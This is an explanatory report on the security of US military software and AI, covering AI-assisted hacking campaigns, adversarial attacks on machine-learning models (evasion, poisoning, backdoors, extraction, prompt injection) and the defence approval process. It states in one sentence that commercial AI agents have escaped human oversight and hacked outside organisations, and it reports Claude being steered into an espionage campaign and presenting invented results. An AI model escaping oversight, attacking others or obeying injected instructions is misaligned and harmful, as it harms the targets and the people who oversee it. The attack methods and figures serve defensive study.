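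Attackers who break into a development system can steal useful information without changing any software. In October 2025 F5, whose equipment manages and protects traffic to applications, disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state it did not name had long had access to its development systems. It had discovered them in August. The hackers took some of the source code of its main product and information on flaws it had not yet made public. F5 and the outside firms it hired found no sign that the hackers had altered the product. Still, CISA warned of an imminent threat to federal networks that used F5's products and ordered civilian agencies to install its updates.

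In 2025, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, completed a multiyear assessment of the Air Force's research and development. It found vulnerabilities that exposed data and worked with the Air Force to fix them. DOT&E also recommends cyber assessments of the department's "software factories" (the teams and tools that build its own software) and their supply chains. Testing only the finished weapon might not reveal that someone tampered with it during development.

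### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Skilled labour limits how many targets a hacking group can attack. People have to study each network, find a flaw, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and decide what to do once they are inside. If AI does much of this work, a group can attack more targets with the same staff, including small defence suppliers that were not worth an expert's time before.

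In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

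The AI also slowed the hackers down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so they had to check its results. Anthropic had good evidence of what happened because the hackers were using its service, but it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check the account. Even so, expert opinion has shifted. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

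On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic initially limited access to a small number of organisations so that they could secure their own software first.

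Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

There is strong evidence of a jump in AI models' ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. Most of them test how well a model can build an exploit. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better still.

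The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI therefore could not say how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The model's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

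A real intrusion also requires a hacker to carry out many steps in sequence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. The journalist Tom Quinn reported at the time that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. That uncertainty matters more for a classified network monitored by staff than for a small supplier with no security staff.

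The jump in exploiting known flaws may hurt the military more than a jump in finding new ones would have. AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a published patch into an attack, while a weapon programme may still take months to test the patch.

### What the same tools give defenders

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software, with the advantage that they own the source code and can start before release. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models such as Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. Fewer false alarms also save engineers time, because they have to check each one. But the flaws still have to be fixed, and finding more of them will not much help a programme that was already behind on fixing the ones it knew about.

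AI may be more useful for watching networks. Several of the failures that GAO found in 2018 were lapses of attention, such as unread logs and ignored alarms, and software can monitor both continuously. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for this kind of work. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the team has planned a complete "Cyber Protection Team" of agents, with roles such as network analyst. It trains the agents and tests them in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's network, where people check their work and retrain them before the next task. The Army also planned to choose two companies, from more than 100 submissions, for Project Griffin, which is meant to build a larger group of agents to defend its networks.

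Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents had strayed from their instructions. Agents from leading AI companies, by contrast, have escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Eubank plans to loosen the restrictions on the Army's agents gradually as they improve. He did not say how many intrusions they had caught or missed, so it is hard to judge how much they help. An agent with permission to read logs and change settings across the Army's network would also be very useful to an intruder who took control of it.

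## How machine learning models are attacked

AI systems face ordinary hacking as well as attacks that exploit how a model learns and produces outputs. Some of the latter require no break-in, because the attacker can change the model's input from outside, for example by painting a vehicle or writing a sentence that the model will process.

The usual classification of these attacks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can access. Attackers may want to compromise a model's integrity, availability or confidentiality, which researchers in this field usually call "privacy". Attackers of generative models, such as chatbots, may also aim for misuse, which means getting the model to do something its developer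 has forbidden.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Main aim | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Integrity | Control over what the model sees |
| Data poisoning | During training | Integrity or availability | Control over some of the training data |
| Backdoor | During training and again after deployment | Integrity | Control over some training data or the model itself, and later over an input |
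| Model extraction | After deployment | Confidentiality | Ability to send the model queries |
| Prompt injection | After deployment | Any of the three, or misuse | Ability to put text where the model will read it |

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Many real cases fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system would hold up against the worst possible attacker, so a successful white-box experiment does not show that a real attacker could do the same.

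### Evasion

An enemy who wants to evade a drone's detector might, for example, fix a printed panel to the roof of a missile launcher.

Let x be the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and let y be the right answer. The model f turns x into an output, and a loss function L measures how wrong that output is. The attacker looks for a list of changes, δ, that solves this problem:

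maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker makes the model as wrong as possible without changing any element of the input by more than ε, which is usually too small a change for a person to notice.

A simple model shows why this works. Its input is an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it classifies the image as containing a vehicle. One picture of a lorry scores +1.5, so the model classifies it correctly.

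An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.01, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, so the model no longer detects the lorry.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The total change is typically about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which leaves the score close to +1.5. Hiding the lorry would take a change 75 times as large, and an engineer could test millions of noisy images without seeing one. A model can therefore be extremely reliable under random noise and still be easy to attack. Larger images widen the gap, because the attacker's effect grows with the number of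 pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

Neural networks are not linear, but they respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. The attacker therefore uses the gradient in place of the weights, because it measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Researchers fooled linear spam filters in 2004, and around 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to do the same to neural networks.

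An attacker who doesn't have the weights can train a substitute model and hope it resembles the real one. In the example, an attacker whose substitute has the right sign for 90 per cent of the weights can lower the score by 1.6, which is just enough to hide the lorry. At 80 per cent, the score falls by only 1.2 and the attack fails. An attacker who can query the real model may not need a substitute, because recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

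An attacker who has not broken into a drone cannot adjust every pixel in its camera's images, so physical attacks change a small part of the scene by a large amount. In the example, a patch that shifted each pixel by 0.5 would need to cover just over 150 of the 10,000 pixels. But the attacker would need to control each of those pixels separately, and a distant camera blurs the fine detail of a printed pattern.

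Recent field tests have had mixed results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a model that finds cars from above, using full knowledge of the model to design their patches. In simulation, the best design was a set of three strips around the car, which cut the model's confidence in detecting an object by about 86 per cent on average. In the real world, a single printed sheet on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, worked better than the strips, cutting confidence by 66 to 80 per cent. Someone who had relied on the simulation would therefore have chosen the wrong design. The test also used an old model, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

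Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, accounted for more of the physical limits in their design. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to see what their printer could produce, kept the decal small enough for one flat panel of a vehicle, and removed detail that a camera at altitude would miss. At the resolution they assumed, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image. They designed the decals with full access to two models and also tested them on others.

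Researchers compared each decal with a control of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. In simulation, the special pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against a detector, though it added 12 points against one model that labels every pixel. They detected no effect from printed decals in the real world, but that test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 per cent. Because the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, the test was too weak to settle whether the decals work.

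The attack can be much stronger at close range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest was filmed from an approaching car. The detector found the person with over 90 per cent confidence when the paper was blank, but did not find them at all when the pattern was printed on it. Printed patches are therefore probably a greater danger to a ground robot than to a high-flying drone.

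The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and add the doctored examples to the data with the correct labels. In the linear example, this pushes the model towards smaller weights, because an attacker can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Smaller weights also make the model less sensitive to real evidence, which helps explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. Other methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer, but they tend to be slow or to cover only some inputs, and a bright patch may well exceed that size.

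Published defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got past 10 methods for detecting doctored inputs, and another that defeated 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on this problem called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks as growing more complex while requiring less and less knowledge of the target. Many of the programme's public products are testing tools. DOT&E lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, and APRICOT, a data set of adversarial patches.

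GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. In March 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) quoted Turek, a DARPA official, who said that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the department's AI office. That phrase means only that the defences compared well with others. A year later, NIST still considered it an open problem to design a model that resists evasion and stays accurate.

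### Data poisoning

A crude poisoning attack makes the model worse at everything, and engineers will usually notice because its test scores fall. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour in only a few cases. An enemy might want a detector to miss one type of launcher but still find everything else, which would hardly affect its average test score.

The attacker has to get examples into the training data but does not always need to control the labels. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of Air Force AI, warns that an enemy can also influence the data when engineers retrain a model after deployment. An enemy could, for example, cover its launchers to look like lorries and drive them along roads it knows American drones film. American staff may then label the launchers as lorries in good faith, and the next version of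 the detector will learn the mistake.

Most documented cases of poisoning involve systems that kept learning from data supplied by the public. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot less than 24 hours after release because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. A military detector that learns only from footage reviewed by staff is harder to poison.

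Attackers can more easily tamper with the training data of commercial language models, because it includes huge amounts of public text that nobody has read in full. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models generally learned from more text.

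The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to train a model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the total. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

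The study shows that poisoning a large model may be much easier than people had thought, but it does not show that anyone could take over a model on GenAI.mil this way. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

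Defenders can filter the training data and keep records of where each item came from. Filters work better against large amounts of poisoned data than against a few ordinary-looking examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a mathematical result on the limits of defences against attacks that target one subgroup of the data, such as a single type of vehicle. For the commercial models, the department has to rely on the developer's filters and records.

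### Backdoors

To use a backdoor, an attacker must first plant the hidden behaviour and later present the trigger. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing could have a backdoor that makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. A good trigger rarely appears in normal use, because the owners might otherwise discover it by accident.

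An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. A supplier or an insider could also edit the weights or the training code directly. Ordinary testing is a weak defence because, according to the National Academies chapter, nobody can try every possible trigger. Defenders therefore look for signs of tampering in the model itself.

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, measured how well backdoors in AI models can be detected. The organisers trained large numbers of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams wrote programs to identify the tampered models, and the organisers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is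 fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computing.

In a 2024 competition round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from tampered ones perfectly. The testers then ran these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker might accept a weak backdoor if the trigger will appear many times. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in a 2023 round on question-answering models lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. Still, a perfect score did not guarantee success against a slightly different attack.

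The programme also found "natural" trojans in models that nobody had tampered with. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An enemy who discovers this shortcut can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Natural trojans also cause false alarms, because a detector may flag a model that nobody has tampered with.

The TrojAI teams could weaken a backdoor by retraining the model or removing parts of it, but they could not be sure that nothing remained. Backdoors are harder to deal with in large language models, because the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, so even its best results are weak evidence about the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

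One experiment suggests that defenders could detect a backdoor while the model is running. The testers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, and for most of the planted backdoors it detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active. But they needed examples of the trigger to train it, which a real defender would not have. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on inputs, and monitoring for odd behaviour.

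### Model extraction

Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy it, as in the distillation of commercial chatbots. In a military case, an enemy might capture a drone intact. Its engineers could show the drone's camera thousands of pictures and record which ones the detector marks, even if they could not read the model's weights from the drone's memory.

Attackers who physically possess a chip can also measure the electromagnetic signals it gives off while it runs. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks this way.

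According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model, and even a copy that always behaves the same way can require a prohibitive amount of computing. An attacker rarely needs either, since extraction is often only a step towards evasion. In the linear example, a substitute with nine-tenths of the signs right was enough to hide the lorry.

The owner of an online model can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious ones. A determined attacker can get around both defences, for example by spreading the queries over many accounts. Neither defence helps much if the attacker captures a drone that carries the model, because the owner can no longer see or limit the queries.

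An attacker can also use queries to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether the model was trained on a particular example, often by checking for the smaller errors that models make on examples they have already seen. An enemy might use this to find out whether American analysts had pictures of a new vehicle. Engineers can limit the leak with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the model.

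### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish between them. If an email contains the sentence "forward this conversation to the following address", a model asked to summarise the email may follow that instruction instead. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, and does not need access to the model or the user's computer.

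The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot that reads a doctored document may write a false summary, while an agent may send out files or change settings. The Army wants its Project Griffin agents to read data from sensors across its network and act against intruders automatically. Some of that data comes from the intruders, who name the files and accounts they create and might be able to put instructions to the agents in those names. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worried about a similar danger: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

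*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material they handled. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

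These rates depend on how skilled the participants were and how hard they tried, so they are not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Even 0.5 per cent is high for an agent that reads hostile text all day, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent.

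Newer models may be harder to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that some earlier methods, in which one language model learns to write attacks on another, found no successful attacks against frontier models. But it mentions that GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI model, reportedly succeeds. The failure of publicly known methods is therefore only weak evidence that a state with its own researchers would fail.

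Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and add filters to catch such instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to these defences can get past them. Restricting what an agent can do, for example by having a person approve each important action, is safer because it limits what a successful injection can achieve. But human approval works against the purpose of Project Griffin, since the Army wants agents partly because they react faster than people.

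### What war changes

In war, the enemy controls much of what a model's sensors detect. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a DARPA programme on battlefield AI, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that defenders have concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links, and one method can make another easier. If smoke lowers the lorry's score from +1.5 to +0.3, changing each pixel by just over 0.0015 will hide it, compared with 0.01 in the original example. Chinese military writers seem to be thinking along similar lines, as they are interested in combining attacks on data, algorithms and computing power.

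The enemy can also capture hardware. Someone who extracts the weights from a single drone has white-box access to every drone that runs the same model. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips may delay this, and the owner can send the remaining drones a new model. But a pattern that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data, so the update may help less than expected.

Fresh data on the things that matter most is scarce in war. If the enemy introduces a new launcher or camouflage on the first day, the team may have only a few blurred pictures to retrain its detector with. Adversarial training is harder with so little data. *ARMOR* (2026) studies this problem for models that detect cars from above, but its main experiments use a fixed traffic camera, a much easier setting than a battlefield. A team short of pictures may also be tempted to use footage it has not properly checked,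 which makes poisoning easier.

Most experiments leave out difficulties an attacker would face on a real battlefield, such as mud, unknown camera angles and uncertainty about the model. Thermal cameras add another difficulty, because a pattern of coloured ink has little effect on a thermal image. Extra sensors make attacks harder but are not a complete defence, since researchers have attacked several types of input at once.

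An enemy is often better off using a plain decoy or a tarpaulin, which is cheap, needs no knowledge of the model and may fool human analysts too. Civilian attackers already seem to prefer simple tricks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. The researchers found 100 designed to fool it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images instead of calculating the best possible change. In another case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service.

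An attacker may also use ordinary hacking instead of these attacks. The National Academies chapter ranks cyber access to the AI's data, software and outputs as the first and most important risk, and says good network security should stop many attacks on the model too. An optimised pattern is probably most useful to an enemy who has already captured or stolen a model and can print the same pattern for hundreds of vehicles.

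It is still unclear how well such attacks would work on real military equipment. DARPA's *SABER* says that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and calls the risks to battlefield AI "largely unknown". Bastian's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to find out. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a plan to build a red team for military AI over 24 months. After four months of planning, the team was to spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in a series of exercises, then do the same with drones.

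The design addresses several weaknesses of earlier experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attacker's ignorance matters. It will also face several sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicles and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, so the exercises will probably continue into 2027.

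## How defence software gets security approval

The legal basis for security approval is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, and requires the agency to run a security programme based on NIST's standards. NIST wrote the Risk Management Framework (RMF) as the procedure for doing this.

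### Who can approve a system

According to *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), the secretary of defense delegates this responsibility to the chief information officer (CIO), who is in charge of the department's information technology. The CIO sets the rules for the rest of the department, chiefly in Department of Defense instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022).

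The CIO also delegates system approval to the military services and combatant commands, which appoint authorizing officials for particular missions or technologies. According to Carroll, the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them, for areas such as aircraft, finance and space operations. These areas can overlap. A system that monitors buildings on an air base could fall to the civil engineering official, the security forces official or both, depending on who uses it.

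Contractors can assess a system, but only a government official can accept the risk of running it. The Air Force's definition of an authorisation to operate (ATO) includes the risk to other organisations and to the nation, because an intruder may use one system to reach another.

An ATO is for one mission, so it does not automatically extend to other users. Suppose an Air Force headquarters has approval to use a mapping program in a guarded building, and an Army unit wants to run the same program on tablets in the field. An enemy might capture a tablet, so neither the Air Force's approval nor the program's place on a list of approved software establishes that the Army's use is safe. When two units use the software in nearly the same way, there is less reason to require a second approval, and an official can, at least in principle, reuse the first assessment.

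### The seven steps, applied to a drone swarm

Carroll follows an invented programme through the approval process. A manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, wants to field a commercial drone swarm that uses AI. Air Force, Army and Navy units want it too. Carroll based the example on the experience of officials, programme managers and contractors, so it shows problems that can occur but not how common they are.

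The first step is to prepare. The organisation decides who will do what, how much risk it will accept and how it will monitor its systems, while the programme works out what information its system will handle. Porchia and Finkenstadt count 18 tasks in this step, shared between the CIO of the service or agency and other senior officials. The step produces roles, requirements and templates. Mistakes at this stage often go unnoticed until much later, when an official rejects the programme's paperwork for lacking a document the team did not know it needed.

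The manager of the drone swarm must first find an authorizing official. Candidates include the Air Force's aircraft official, because the product flies, and the Army's security forces official, because the drones will defend bases. The Navy and the agency that runs the department's networks also have plausible candidates. No central directory lists these officials, but the manager eventually finds one in the Air Force with authority over at least one of the missions. Officials also differ in what they require. One asks for fixed templates, while another wants to connect the system to a monitoring service and send assessors to read the code.

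The programme next categorizes the system by listing the types of information it will process, store or send, and judging how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The authorizing official has to agree with the categorization, which determines how strict the controls must be. For the swarm, a leaked maintenance record might do little harm, while an altered target location could kill people.

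The contractor also needs an unclassified copy of the system for writing and testing updates. It needs its own ATO, and the manager must decide whether to build it to impact level 4 or 5. Both levels cover controlled unclassified information, but level 5 is for "national security systems" and its requirements are stricter and more expensive. One test for such a system is whether it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", and commanders tend to think their own systems meet that test.

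A development copy does not fly missions, so level 4 might be enough. The manager chooses level 5 because moving up a level halfway through would be much more disruptive than starting at level 5. Carroll presents this as a burden that the rules may not require. But the SolarWinds hackers attacked through a build system, so strong protection for a development system may still be worthwhile.

The programme then selects its controls from NIST's catalogue of over 1,000, which NIST intended organisations to choose from rather than apply in full. The baseline, or standard starting set, for most military and intelligence systems contains several hundred. Each control has a code, such as AC-7 for failed login attempts and SR-4 for records of where components came from. The programme writes its selection into a security plan and explains any changes to the baseline. An authorizing official who disagrees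 can send the plan back.

In the example, the manager and the contractor propose several hundred controls, and the official agrees that all of them apply. The manager asks to start with the most important ones and add the rest later. The official refuses, fearing that the programme will stop working on security once it has its ATO. This fear is reasonable because an attacker may need only one missing safeguard. But a team that has to implement every control first cannot release its software in small batches and improve it as it goes.

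To implement the controls, the contractor sets up the technical safeguards and writes the rules that staff must follow. The programme can inherit some controls from an approved platform. The team collects evidence that each control is in place, such as scan results and policy documents, and uploads it to a repository. Missing evidence can delay approval even when the safeguard works.

The swarm's contractor has tools that could update much of this evidence automatically. The team writes fixed documents instead, because it expects the assessor will not know the tools. The documents are accurate when written but may be out of date by the time the official reads them.

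An assessor next checks whether the controls are in place and work as the plan describes. Carroll found that methods range from a phone call to a physical inspection. The assessor records the findings in a security assessment report. The team then fixes the problems or enters them in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The swarm's assessor plans for one or two weeks but needs about a month, partly because they have never worked with AI and ask for documents that make no sense for a model.

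The authorizing official reads all this material, known as the package, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can refuse, ask for more evidence or sign a memo that states when the system can start running and when the approval expires. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, programmes typically receive a conditional approval that specifies how they must monitor the system. An ATO generally lasts up to three years, unless a major change ends it sooner.

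The official returns the swarm's package because a document is missing, although the system is secure enough. The manager resubmits the package and gets an ATO for only one year, because the programme has no guaranteed money to maintain its security after that.

The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system runs. The team scans for new flaws, installs patches, records changes and reviews the controls at least once a year. A significant change can send the system back for assessment, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. When the drones need a software fix, the manager can install it and risk an objection, or wait for the official's decision while the drones fly with known faults.

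### A second approval for intelligence data

The swarm needs more than the Air Force's ATO because its software uses raw intelligence as well as finished reports. Raw intelligence can reveal how an agency obtained it. For instance, an intercepted phone call may show whose phone the agency is tapping. Agencies therefore usually classify such data as sensitive compartmented information, which only people with specific permission can see.

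The CIO of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has the authority to accept risks to this data on their behalf and delegates it to officials in those agencies. The department's CIO does not have this authority. A few military officials can accept risks for both the department and the intelligence agencies, but they have to follow both sets of rules. The swarm's manager cannot look up the right intelligence official, because the directories are on secure networks that outsiders cannot use.

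The Army official reviews the Air Force's package and disagrees with its assessment, so the manager prepares another package for the Army. One product now needs at least four approvals, covering the development copy, Air Force use, Army use and the intelligence data, and the Navy might well want a fifth.

The intelligence approval has a good security reason, since the agencies that would lose their sources should have a say in the risk. The different templates and assessment methods are harder to justify, because they add work without obviously protecting anything. Carroll expects double approvals to become more common as the military uses more raw intelligence.

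### Why AI fits the process badly

Much of the approval process works as well for AI as for other software. Passwords, encryption and logs help protect a model's weights and training data from theft, and ordinary hacking may be the greatest threat to both. The process is much less effective at establishing how a model will behave.

The Department of Defense's main attempt to adapt the process is its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). Under the guide, a model does not need its own ATO, but the infrastructure that hosts it does. A team assesses the model through a shorter procedure called "Assess Only". It then adds the results to the infrastructure's package, along with information on where the model came from, how its developers trained it and how it performed in tests. The authorizing official considers the model and the infrastructure together.

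This arrangement saves work, because adding a model to an approved system usually does not require a new ATO. However, officials may trust a poorly tested model too much because its server is well protected. The guide advises authorizing officials to consider a model's performance but does not make them responsible for it. For a targeting system, performance and security are hard to separate, because an enemy can exploit any pattern that makes the detector fail.

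#### Training data

An assessor can check who had access to the training data and whether the team recorded its source. But nobody can inspect millions of images closely, and a poisoned image may look normal. The guide recommends integrity checks, which can show that someone has changed a file since the team first recorded it, but not that the data was poisoned before then.

The problem is worse for commercial language models. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Even with full access to a developer's training text, an assessor would have little chance of finding so few documents.

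#### Behaviour that the code does not reveal

In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the lines that decide who may open a file and work out what they do. In a machine learning system, the code mostly describes how to run the calculations, while the model's behaviour depends on its weights. A reviewer can read all the code and still not know whether a detection model will mistake a launcher for a lorry.

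Vulnerability scans are similarly limited because they mostly compare software with lists of known flaws. They can reveal an outdated library but not a backdoor in a model's weights. Engineers therefore have to test the model's behaviour, but they cannot try every possible input. According to the guide, there is no single standard for how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

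#### Frequent retraining

A team that retrains a detector every week will produce 156 versions during a three-year authorization to operate (ATO). Each version has different weights and may make different mistakes. If the team sends every version back for a full assessment, the detector may fall behind changes in the enemy's equipment, but without any reassessment, a poisoned version could go into use under an approval for an older one.

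The Department of Defense advises teams to decide before deployment when they will retrain a model, to scan each new model, and to get a new authorization for the system if its risk has changed. It is hard to know whether the risk has changed, because retraining can introduce a weakness that the standard tests do not detect. Porchia and Finkenstadt propose research into ways to certify part of a model's update without certifying the whole system again. A model that keeps learning while in use is even harder to assess, because it may have changed by the time the assessor finishes.

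#### Assessors without machine learning skills

A good assessor of a military AI system needs to understand the model, the likely attacks, the mission and the approval process. Few people know all four. Carroll reports that some assessors already struggle with older technology such as the cloud, and ask programmes that run there for paperwork about physical hardware. An assessor who doesn't understand a model may complete a whole checklist and still miss the main risk.

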